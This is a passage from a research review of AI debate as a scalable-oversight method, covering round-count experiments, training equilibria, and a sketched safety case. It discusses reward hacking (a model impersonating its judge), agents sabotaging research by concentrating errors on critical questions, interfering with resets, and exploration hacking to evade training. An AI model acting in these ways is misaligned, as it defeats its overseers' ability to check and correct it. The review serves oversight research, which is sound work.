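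Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debates with a fixed length of five turns. They used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weaker models judged the debates and averaged 49.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing between the two answers. The judges averaged 57.0% when they read five turns from each strong model written without contact with the other, and 62.1% when the strong models could change their minds and stop as soon as they agreed.

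Stopping early may have helped in that last version, but the experts were also cooperating instead of trying to win. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The method therefore depends heavily on the experts being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume.

In one recent experiment, more rounds seem to have helped much more when a small model debated a far stronger one than when the models were similar. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), two models judged the same pairs of answers and then debated their verdicts for up to three rounds of rebuttals. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points when Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, but by only 0.5 to 5 points for pairs of similar models.

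Part of the large gain may be a scoring error. If the program couldn't read a model's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the small model later giving a readable answer. The saved data don't show how often the first verdict was unreadable. The paper treats the result as only suggestive.

### Results by number of rounds

| Experiment | Task | Debaters | Judge | Rounds | Baseline | Result |
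|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Digits, mostly hidden | Search program | Image classifier | 2 or 3 | Random pixels: 48.2% or 59.4% | 85.2% or 88.9% |
| Human debates of 2022 | Hidden story | People | People | 1 or 2 turns | No debate | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | People | People | Judge could stop | Consultancy: 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, main test | Hidden story | Language models | People | 3 | Question only: 60% | 88% |
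| Khan and colleagues, appendix | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 1 to 6 | Shorter debates | Steady for a strong judge, falls for weaker ones |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine question sets | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four language models | 1 or 3 | One round | No significant change |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Choosing the better of two answers | Pairs of judge models | The same models | Up to 3 rebuttals | First verdict | Gains of 0.5 to 31.7 points, possibly from scoring errors |
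| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and logic | Five language models | Five weaker models | Opening, or opening and 2 more | Opening only | No measurable change |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level questions | Pairs of language models | Two weaker models | 5 | Separate arguments: 57.0% | 49.2% |

The best evidence that the benefit of extra rounds levels off comes from the comparisons by Khan et al., Kenton et al. and Elasky et al., because they changed the number of rounds and kept the task the same. All three used models as judges. Human judges might benefit more from extra rounds, or they might lose track of the debate sooner.

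### Possible reasons for the plateau

Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often. This preference alone can't explain the fall in accuracy, because both debaters have the same space. Length alone also doesn't explain the poor result in Jiang and colleagues' debates, since the judges did better after reading the same number of turns from experts who hadn't interacted. A cleaner test would vary the number of rounds while keeping the total number of words fixed.

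Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. When the wrong verdict came from a debate, the honest debater had used evidence poorly in 67% of cases and hadn't properly answered the opponent in 26%. Debaters also often reused quotations from earlier rounds. The researchers think better quotations would stop accuracy from falling in longer debates, but they based this on reading transcripts and didn't test it directly.

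They also suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo, a strong judge, rate drafts for persuasiveness, it gave the dishonest debater's arguments lower ratings in later rounds. The weaker judges may have lost track of arguments that GPT-4-Turbo could still follow.

**The judge's limits.** The different results for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo support this explanation, but a stronger judge doesn't necessarily get more from extra rounds. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the Qwen pair with a larger model that was much better at assessing the proposer's solution unaided. The rebuttals still didn't help, as the result was 0.847 after the critic's opening and 0.837 after the full debate.

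The smaller judge made some of its mistakes by being too sceptical. In a sample of cases, it first accepted a solution that both debaters endorsed, then rejected it after the longer debate because of a counterexample it had made up, often with arithmetic errors. Removing the instructions to be sceptical raised its full-debate score from 0.833 to 0.847, which matched its score after the opening alone, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

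The design may also have limited what the rebuttals could do. The critic had to choose its position before the speeches and couldn't change it. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted the critic's view. If so, more speeches from a critic that was wrong at the start would be unlikely to help.

The three main comparisons of round numbers prompted existing models to debate, and none trained them to win over several rounds. Kenton and colleagues point out that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack what their opponents said earlier. Their models had also been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers. Training for debate could change the results in either direction, by teaching the honest debater to expose errors or the dishonest one to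 hide them, but these experiments didn't test this.

The judge's confidence is another possible measure of whether a debate has gone on long enough, but confidence can rise without accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate made them more accurate than consultancy did. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose more with consultancy (20.0%) than with debate (9.9%). A judge who has stopped changing their mind may therefore only have become more certain of a mistake.

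### How these debates differ from the ones in the proofs

In the recursive protocols, each round replaces the current claim with a smaller one, and the judge rules only on the last claim. Each round in these experiments instead adds text about the original question, and the judge has to weigh all of it. The debaters don't have to settle on one disputed point, so they can repeat themselves or change the subject.

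A plateau doesn't refute the theorems, because the experiment may have used too few rounds to test them. The halving protocol, for example, needs about 20 rounds for a million-step computation if the judge can check only one step. An experiment with one, three and six rounds would get flat results near chance.

Accuracy can also level off because the question needs only one exchange, as with Elasky and colleagues' programming problems. The proposer claims that a program works on every valid input, and a critic can refute this by naming one input on which it fails. This is the two-statement debate from the complexity hierarchy, so a third statement adds nothing if the judge can run the program on that input. If the judge has to trace a long program by hand, more rounds could help by narrowing the dispute to one line, but the experiment didn't require the rebuttals to do this.

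A single quotation may settle a question about a story, so a debater can win in one round by finding it. If the debater misses it at first, five more rounds may not help them find it.

With perfect play, judges' accuracy would be near chance with too few rounds and near 100% with enough. The accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges instead levelled off well above chance but well below 100%. The judges' mistakes must therefore come from something the theorem assumes does not happen, such as debaters overlooking evidence or judges misunderstanding it.

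A gain from more rounds wouldn't confirm the theorems about debate. In the pixel game, part of the gain came from the judge seeing more of the image. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, consultancy also improved with more rounds, although it lacks the opponent that the theorems depend on. To support the theorems, an experiment would have to show that the extra rounds helped the honest debater locate the false part of an argument.

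### Small improvements and rare failures

Many of these experiments are too small to show that an extra round has no effect. Kenton and colleagues had 128 questions per task. If a judge was right about 70% of the time and the results for one and three rounds were independent, a single task would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points. Combining all nine tasks would reduce the detectable difference to about five points. For Khan and colleagues' 400 questions, at 75% accuracy, it is about nine points. Using the same questions in both conditions can make a comparison more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a gain of one or two points.

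Obfuscated arguments create a different problem. Suppose a dishonest debater could use them to win 2% of all debates, each of which the honest side would otherwise have won. Accuracy would fall by two percentage points, which is less than the standard error of a 400-question test at 75% accuracy. A developer might reasonably ignore such a small drop, but training would reward the debater for finding more questions where obfuscated arguments work.

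Irving complained that experiments since 2020 were too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and Barnes called for very high reliability instead of a significant gain over a baseline. Both points apply here. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving added that Barnes's experiments used a high standard for success, unlike some of the later ones.

Sample-size calculations support Barnes's argument. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% with 80% power takes roughly 1,100 debates in each of two independent groups. Ruling out accuracy below 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes only 59 debates if none ends in a wrong verdict. Ruling out accuracy below 99% takes 299. A researcher could spend hours on each of 59 debates, but probably not on each of 2,200.

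Michael and colleagues' two best judges came close to this standard, with no mistakes in 36 debates. Taken at face value, this rules out accuracy below about 92%. But choosing the best judges after seeing their results makes them look more reliable than they are, so they would need to repeat this result on new debates. Better judges might also prevent many ordinary mistakes, since inattention contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates.

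High accuracy on these tasks still wouldn't show that debate can handle obfuscation. Each debater in Khan and colleagues' main experiment made three arguments of at most 150 words, and 450 words is far too few for an argument with hundreds of steps. The debaters could also search the story for a quotation that exposed a lie, whereas an obfuscated argument works because neither side can find its flaw.

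The programming problems are somewhat closer. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to one giant function containing all the code for a task, which is probably full of bugs that even its author can't locate. Elasky and colleagues say the concern doesn't directly apply to their work because they take the theory to assume a single argument and rebuttal, but prover-estimator debate can run for many rounds. Their critic could also face this problem if it correctly suspected that a long program was wrong but couldn't name an input on which it failed. To find out how judges deal with such cases, an experiment would have to include them deliberately and report the results separately, since a few would hardly affect the average over 976 problems.

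## Whether training reaches the play that the proofs assume

The theorems describe debaters who already play well, but a developer has to train them to do so. In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed as an assumption that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing strategy alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a partial justification in 2023. In their protocols, an honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, can earn more reward on average than one who argues for the wrong answer, even with a realistic limit on computation. But training can only reinforce what a model tries, and it stops after a finite number of updates, whether or not the model has reached an equilibrium.

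### Fixed and moving targets

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each keep training to beat the other's latest move. One switches to paper, the other to scissors, the first to rock, and the cycle never ends. If one move beat everything, both would soon settle on it. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for their protocol, saying that training towards a dominant strategy is in practice much more stable and tractable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they report no training experiment.

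The argument is plausible for Bob, whose recipe in FBS debate stays the same however Alice changes. When an ordinary program can carry out that recipe, only Alice needs training, against a fixed opponent. She still has to learn from a weak signal, because a lie may make her lose as little as a fraction ρ^-d of her debates.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so every update to Alice can make his training out of date. Developers could retrain Bob after each change, but if that took 100 updates each time, 1,000 updates to Alice would require 100,000 to Bob. The uneven rewards across rounds may slow training further for both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. The known guarantees for such methods mostly cover much simpler games than debates between neural networks. Buhl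 and colleagues cite a result that an equilibrium takes only linear time to compute when a table can list every strategy. They call this weak evidence because no table could list every possible argument.

### How fast players can learn a very large game

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who repeat the same game T times, each choosing from N possible arguments. It measures learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have won by using the best single argument every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most g, their average play is within 2g of an equilibrium.

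An argument of 150 words takes up about 7,200 bits, so N, the number of possible messages, is about 2^7200. Methods that consider each message separately are infeasible, so the theorem gives each player an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The oracle isn't enough in general, because a player who always gives the exact best reply is predictable. Regret of order √N is then unavoidable, so the guarantee is vacuous until T exceeds about 2^3600.

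Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader solves this problem by adding random noise to the rewards before each search. It has expected regret of O(√(T ln N)) and uses one oracle call per debate. If the hidden constant is 1, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 500,000 debates and to 0.01 after about 50 million. These numbers of debates are large but not absurd, and doubling the length of the arguments only doubles them.

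However, the theorem leaves out the hardest part of training, because it counts each oracle call as one unit of time even though the oracle has to find the best of 2^7200 messages. A language model trained for a while may find a good reply, but nothing guarantees that it finds the best one. The result also describes average play over all T debates, while a developer normally deploys the final model. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players can use each move a third of the time on average and still be completely predictable in every game.

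Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The noisiest version gave significantly more correct verdicts than the control without noise (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because they compared three noisy versions with the control and didn't train the models.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) improves the theory for games in which a small unknown set of r strategies always earns more than the rest. It bounds a stricter measure called swap regret, which compares a player's results with what the player would have won by consistently replacing each strategy with a better one. The bound is O(√(T r³ log r)), which doesn't depend on N. If the constant in the bound is 1, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 per debate takes about 230,000 debates for r = 10 and 460 million for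 r = 100.

Their example of a good set is the set of grammatical, relevant arguments. A well-written lie would also belong to this set, so learning to stay within it doesn't make a debater honest. Their algorithm also relies on an oracle.

### Learning what the judge will accept

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that these models of learning never require the debaters to learn the judge's standards. In their own model, each debate brings a new question, and the two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the verdict but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the debaters' regrets. Bob's regret leaves out debates that he couldn't have won because Alice had a correct answer and an irrefutable argument for it.

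Alice's accuracy depends heavily on what the debaters try to minimise. If Bob minimises only his worst-case losses, all his strategies are equally good, because in the worst case Alice is always right and he always loses. He could therefore agree with everything she says. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which such a Bob leaves Alice wrong in at least a quarter of debates on average, however long they continue. With regret as the objective, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably avoid this particular problem, because a Bob who sometimes objected would be rewarded for it.

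In a second example, which is harder to dismiss, opponents who both minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all debates, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake. These small artificial problems show that a correct game doesn't by itself make learning succeed, but they don't show that debate training usually fails.

Wrong verdicts from the judge can also lead to a much larger number of mistakes by the debaters. Let D be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters might have to make with a perfect judge. For some problems, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of k × D mistakes. If D is 10 and the judge errs in 1,000 of a million debates, that is around 10,000 mistakes, ignoring the constant factor, so a 0.1% error rate in the judge becomes about 1% in the answers. In ordinary online learning, where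 the learner sees the labels, 1,000 wrong labels would add only a little over 1,000 mistakes.

### What happened in an actual training run

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. One side, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training judged the debate. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters.

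A steady win rate doesn't show that training has converged, because both sides may still be changing. Kenton and colleagues therefore had each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. To keep training stable, they had reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value.

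| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate also kept its accuracy as training continued, while the model trained without a critic learned to fool the judge and got worse. But debate levelled off below the accuracy that the same model reached with true answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. Inability doesn't fully explain the gap, because Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when they trained him separately with the true answers. But he was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

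The stable result also depended on a word limit for Bob. Without one, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. That run was also moving towards good play, but because this judge rewarded length, good play meant writing longer criticisms.

The same experiments give some evidence on the number of rounds. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought no advantage with the normal judge. The researchers also tested a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning removed and its answers limited to 50 words. With that judge, the reply made verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy. This nearly made up for the judge's weakness, although Alice used the reply largely for bold type, capital letters and accusations.

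### The four claims of the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The safety case makes four claims:

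1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a fraction ε′ of questions.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't rise above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Most of the debate theorems are relevant to the second claim. That claim also depends on judges making no serious systematic errors, which the authors expect to be one of the hardest parts.

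The first claim has three parts. Good debaters of a feasible size must exist, training must have settled, and the play it settled on must be close to the best available. A proof could establish the first part, and flattening rewards are evidence for the second. The third is much harder to establish. Neural network training isn't convex, which means roughly that it can get stuck at a result worse than the best one, and UK AISI points out that learning theory can show when training gets close to the best result only for convex problems.

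Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is that the debaters never explore some strategies that would earn a high reward, though they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. If Bob never makes the one argument that would expose a lie, training can't reinforce that argument, and the debates may appear to have converged. The safety case therefore assumes an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and UK AISI expects this to require new methods for examining the inside of a model.

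*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a broader objection to alignment safety cases.

This 2026 paper argues that they diverge from long-established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides how hazards are reduced throughout a system's life instead of justifying the system after it is developed. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because the data centre and the continued training are designed along with the argument.

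### Training that continues during deployment

A model may behave differently after training, either because the questions change or because it behaved well only to get through training. To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would continue the debates about the agent's answers and actions while it works, and regularly retrain the agent on the results. A separately trained checker would also debate each finished paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every debate.

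Retraining corrects an error only after it has happened, so the damage in the meantime has to be tolerable. Let H be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. The sketch gives the total loss, compared with an aligned system, as

O(H × k × √T + H × ε′ × T).

The first term is the loss from learning late, and the second comes from errors that the debate game leaves uncorrected. Suppose H = 1, k = 100, T is a million, ε′ = 0.001 and the hidden constants are 1. The first term is then 100,000 and the second is 1,000. A system that got everything wrong would lose a million, so the bound still allows about a tenth of the maximum loss. If the developer retrained only every 1,000 decisions, the first term alone would reach a million and the bound would rule out nothing.

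Over a longer deployment, the first term shrinks as a share of the total, but the second still allows an average loss of H × ε′ per decision, however long training continues.

### A thousand wrong answers in a million

With ε = 0.001, a system that gives a million answers gets about 1,000 wrong. Suppose the answers are suggestions for small changes to a program, the errors fall at random, and each takes an hour to fix. Fixing them all would take about 1,000 hours, which may be well worth it for about 999,000 good suggestions.

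Suppose that ten of the million questions are critical, such as whether a change would disable the company's monitoring. If errors fall at random, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of the ten answers is wrong. If a capable model can choose where to fail, it can get all ten wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is then 0.00001, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows.

Li and colleagues' guarantee for each separate question doesn't remove this problem. It makes honesty the best policy on all ten critical questions, but a model that hasn't fully learned that policy can still lie on them. Ten lies in a million answers would barely change its average reward, so training would do little to remove them.

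The fourth claim deals with this by assuming that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The developer then has to show that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many before the next reset. Suppose Z is 10, a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 0.001, so the agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent that could save up its errors could make ten in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors that holds within each run, not just on average.

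The argument also fails if runs can affect each other. Buhl and colleagues mention that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system. Small misleading choices, none strictly false, could also add up over many papers.

### Ideas for high-stakes uses

When one bad action could be disastrous, Z is 1 and retraining afterwards is too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions and retraining on them before the system carries any of them out. Generating many candidates might reduce the expected loss further. They think this could be enough to repair the third claim but not the fourth, because a harmful action might still be carried out.

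They also hope the evidence for the first two claims could do more than establish an error rate. For example, a method for finding situations where a model would behave differently might help developers build training data that closely resembles deployment. And if people make fewer mistakes about more serious matters, the remaining errors might be mostly harmless. The authors say they are far from confident in these ideas.

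UK AISI also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides anything. Like voting on subquestions, this doesn't remove shared errors, and copies of the same model could all choose to get the same questions wrong.

### Using the guarantees before anyone can prove convergence

Developers have to train their systems on some reward, and a reward whose best strategy is dishonest gets more dangerous as training improves. For example, late in the training of Kenton and colleagues' model without a critic, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. If the best strategy is honest, better optimisation and wider exploration should help. A theorem about a game's equilibrium can therefore help developers choose a game long before anyone can prove that training reaches that equilibrium.

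Such a theorem also makes the remaining problem easier to state, because researchers can ask whether a model is passing up reward instead of whether it is secretly scheming, which is hard to define. Self-play has produced superhuman Go programs without a proof that it would, and debate training has at least begun to work. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in earlier training.

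The case against relying on the guarantees is that the unproved step covers the failures that are hardest to notice. If neither debater ever tries the argument that would expose a lie, rewards flatten and win rates settle, just as they would at a true equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring versions couldn't detect this, because a strategy that no version uses never appears in the debates. Using one model for both sides may make the problem worse, since Alice and Bob are likely to overlook the same things. More capable models might also have more control over what they explore, so success with current models is limited evidence about later ones.

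A good proof of the second claim can't compensate for weak evidence for the first. If a developer were 99% sure of each of the other three claims, given the ones before it, but only 60% sure that training had reached an equilibrium, their confidence in the whole argument should be at most about 58%. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch. The theorems give good reason to prefer one training game to another, but little reason to trust a particular trained model with decisions where ten well-chosen errors would be a disaster.

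## Methods for testing an asymptotic claim at finite size

No experiment can refute a bound in big-O notation, because a large enough hidden constant would fit any finite set of results. The bound becomes testable once someone fills in the constants and picks a size. Researchers can then measure the quantities the theorem depends on, test trained systems on problems with known answers, and extrapolate the results to larger sizes.

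| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the theorem | Constants and a value for every variable | A number of rounds, judgements or operations | Whether the values are realistic |
| Measuring its inputs | Arguments, judges and deliberate changes to answers | Estimates of error rates and sensitivity | The worst case, in most arguments |
| Solving small games | A game that a program can solve completely | How far trained players fall short of perfect play | Play in games too large to solve |
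| Sandwiching | Non-experts, a model and experts | How close the non-experts get to the experts | Results on questions that experts can't judge |
| Misaligned test models | A model trained to misbehave | How much misbehaviour survives the safety method | Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody planted |
| Extending a curve | Results at several sizes | A forecast for larger sizes | Changes that begin beyond the data |

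### Putting numbers into the theorem

Cryptographers had a similar problem in the 1990s. A security proof typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a hard mathematical problem. In its asymptotic form, the proof establishes only that an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out what such a proof guarantees for a key of a particular length.

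One signature scheme signs a document by hashing it to a number and applying a secret RSA key. The proof converts any successful forger into a method for breaking RSA, but the conversion works only if the hash value the forger will use is guessed correctly in advance. If the forger can compute 2^60 hash values and see 2^30 genuine signatures, the guess is right only about once in 2^60 attempts. So if an attacker with a given amount of time can break RSA with probability at most 2^-61 (about 4 × 10^-19), the proof guarantees only that the forger succeeds at most half the time.

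This didn't mean that forgery was easy, and Bellare and Rogaway still considered the scheme viable. But anyone who wanted a meaningful guarantee from the proof needed a longer key. They also designed a scheme that adds a random seed to the hashing, for which the forger's chance of success is almost the same as the chance of breaking RSA. To match the new scheme's guarantee at 1,024 bits, the older scheme needs a 3,447-bit key, which makes signing take about 38 times as long with standard arithmetic.

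Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style often has limited relevance to real security and frequently produces misleading papers. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, complained that leading researchers often still didn't take the looseness of proofs seriously enough, even for protocols of practical importance. An extreme case is the Blum-Blum-Shub random-number generator. Some people took an asymptotic theorem to mean that the generator could safely produce nine bits per step with a 768-bit key. With the constants included, the theorem's limit on the attacker's computing time is negative, so it guarantees no security at that size.

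The same check works for debate. Settling one disputed judgement in doubly-efficient debate takes about 20 million answers with the constants Brown-Cohen and colleagues published. A tighter analysis of the same proof reduces this to about 340,000. As with the signature scheme, a large number may reflect a loose proof rather than a bad protocol. Researchers can respond by improving the proof, running the protocol at the larger size, or changing the protocol.

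A machine-checked proof can confirm that the constants are right, which is useful because mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, corrected the main theorem of prover-estimator debate about a year after publishing it. For doubly-efficient debate, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each player asks the oracle, but not memory use or other running time. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

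*Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) also announced a Lean proof about predictors that a given set of tests can't tell apart from the truth. The construction of Bob in prover-estimator debate relies on a similar idea. The predictor's size is O(|Y| log |Y| / ε²), where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes (for Bob, the combinations of true and false subclaims) and ε is how well the tests may still distinguish the predictor from the truth.

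The proof assistant Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. In 2019, researchers found an attack on one mode of TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures web connections, even though earlier analyses, some automated, had found that mode secure. Likewise, a Lean proof about debate can't show that people's answers behave like independent draws with a fixed probability.

### Estimating stability by changing the answers

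UK AISI suggests that researchers may be able to test the assumptions behind a theoretical argument without needing tasks beyond human ability. One of its open problems is to find out whether stability fails in practice, by making small changes and observing their effect on people and AI systems.

A researcher could start with an argument whose subclaims already have answers, change some of those answers, and ask a person or model to draw the conclusion again. The researcher would then measure how often the conclusion reverses, which depends heavily on how the changes are chosen. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority decides. If each answer has a 10% chance of flipping, the conclusion changes roughly once in 50,000 tries. Someone who can choose which answers to change can reverse it every time by flipping 17 of the 66 supporting answers.

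Changing subclaims at random measures average sensitivity, but the debate theorems depend on the worst case. A search for changes that reverse the conclusion can show that ρ, the fractional block sensitivity, is high. For example, ρ is at least 3 if three sets of subclaims have no members in common and changing any one of the sets reverses the conclusion. Failing to find such sets doesn't show that ρ is low, because the search may have missed them. An argument with 100 subclaims has 4,950 pairs to test, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five.

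With an explicit rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, a program can often calculate ρ without this search. If a person combines the answers by judgement, experiments can only estimate ρ, which is a good reason to make debaters state the rule.

UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might restate the question in more detail and then present several pieces of evidence. If the restatement is wrong, more evidence won't correct the conclusion. The team also expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than deliberate ones, and it wants a theory in which ruling out deliberate mistakes requires less stability. Experiments could compare the two kinds of mistake by having one group change answers at random and another try to reverse the conclusion with the same number of changes.

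The team has a related idea for judges' mistakes. A protocol would assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, rather than that their mistakes are random. It would then check whether any value of ε could reverse the answer and, if so, report the answer as uncertain.

### A guarantee built from error rates per round

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state a guarantee in terms of rates that someone would have to measure or prove. In their protocol, a model makes a claim and a person asks for details and checks them one at a time, with no second debater. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

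Each use of the protocol has to supply two error rates for every round:

- **q** is the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- **1 − c** is the largest chance that the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, so c is the smallest chance of doing it correctly.

A false claim fails a round whenever the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It passes one round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and passes n rounds with probability at most the product of the n one-round bounds. This holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds.

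For true claims, the guarantee also depends on a, the smallest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. A true claim passes n rounds with probability at least the product of a × c over those rounds. Extra rounds make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, q is 0.2, a is 1, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round as the person gets tired. They want to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones.

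| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Both targets guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 98.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.000005% | 80.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.000001% | 78.0% | No |

The guarantee covers any length from two to 11 rounds, but this range is sensitive to c. If c were 0.90 in every round, only a two-round review would qualify, and at 0.89 no length would. Measuring c to within one percentage point when it is near 0.90, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,500 observed checks.

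In other cases, few or no numbers of rounds meet both targets. Suppose a person is checking a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers). The person multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes this test at most half the time. With a fixed budget of effort and stricter targets of accepting at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, only five rounds will do, because four let too many false claims through and six reject too many true ones.

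The other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, only one of which might be violated. The person checks a random requirement in a fifth of rounds and otherwise follows up on the model's answers, which adds no evidence under the bound. With c at 0.9 and a 5% limit on accepting false claims, acceptance takes 1,663 rounds, while the budget allows 20. A true claim's guaranteed chance of surviving 1,663 rounds is about 8 × 10^-77. Acceptance would still take 332 rounds if the person checked a random requirement every time. If the person made no mistakes and the model always answered adequately, checking each requirement once would show whether the schedule meets all 100.

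The value of q can come from mathematics, as in the matrix test. The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold after every possible exchange, including one where the model gives accurate but confusing answers. Zhang and colleagues say that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks isn't evidence for such a bound, and they haven't tested the protocol with people.

They ran a looser version of the protocol with two language models, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and asked it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted it in 18 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure is an estimate of q, since Haiku didn't follow the protocol's checks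 and a different strategy might fool it more often.

### Testing behaviour on problems with known answers

If a game is small enough, a program can work backwards from every possible ending to find the best move in every position. Debates over formulas in which Alice and Bob choose bits suit this method because 20 choices give only about a million possible debates. Researchers could train two players on such a game and then have the program play the best possible reply to each. A trained player's extra losses against the program show how far it is from an equilibrium, including any weakness that neither player discovered in training.

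Repeating this test with more choices would show whether the shortfall grows. A program can handle 30 choices, which give about a billion possible debates, but 100 choices give more than 10^30, which is too many to handle. The method also doesn't test persuasion, because the judge in such a game only evaluates a formula.

For larger games, UK AISI suggests an approximate version, in which researchers freeze one player and keep training the other against it. If the frozen player's reward falls sharply, it had a weakness that earlier training hadn't exposed. If the reward barely changes, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. But the opponent may miss the same strategies. UK AISI also suggests taking many samples from a trusted model to see how much better the best one is. An argument that appears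 in one sample in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 samples.

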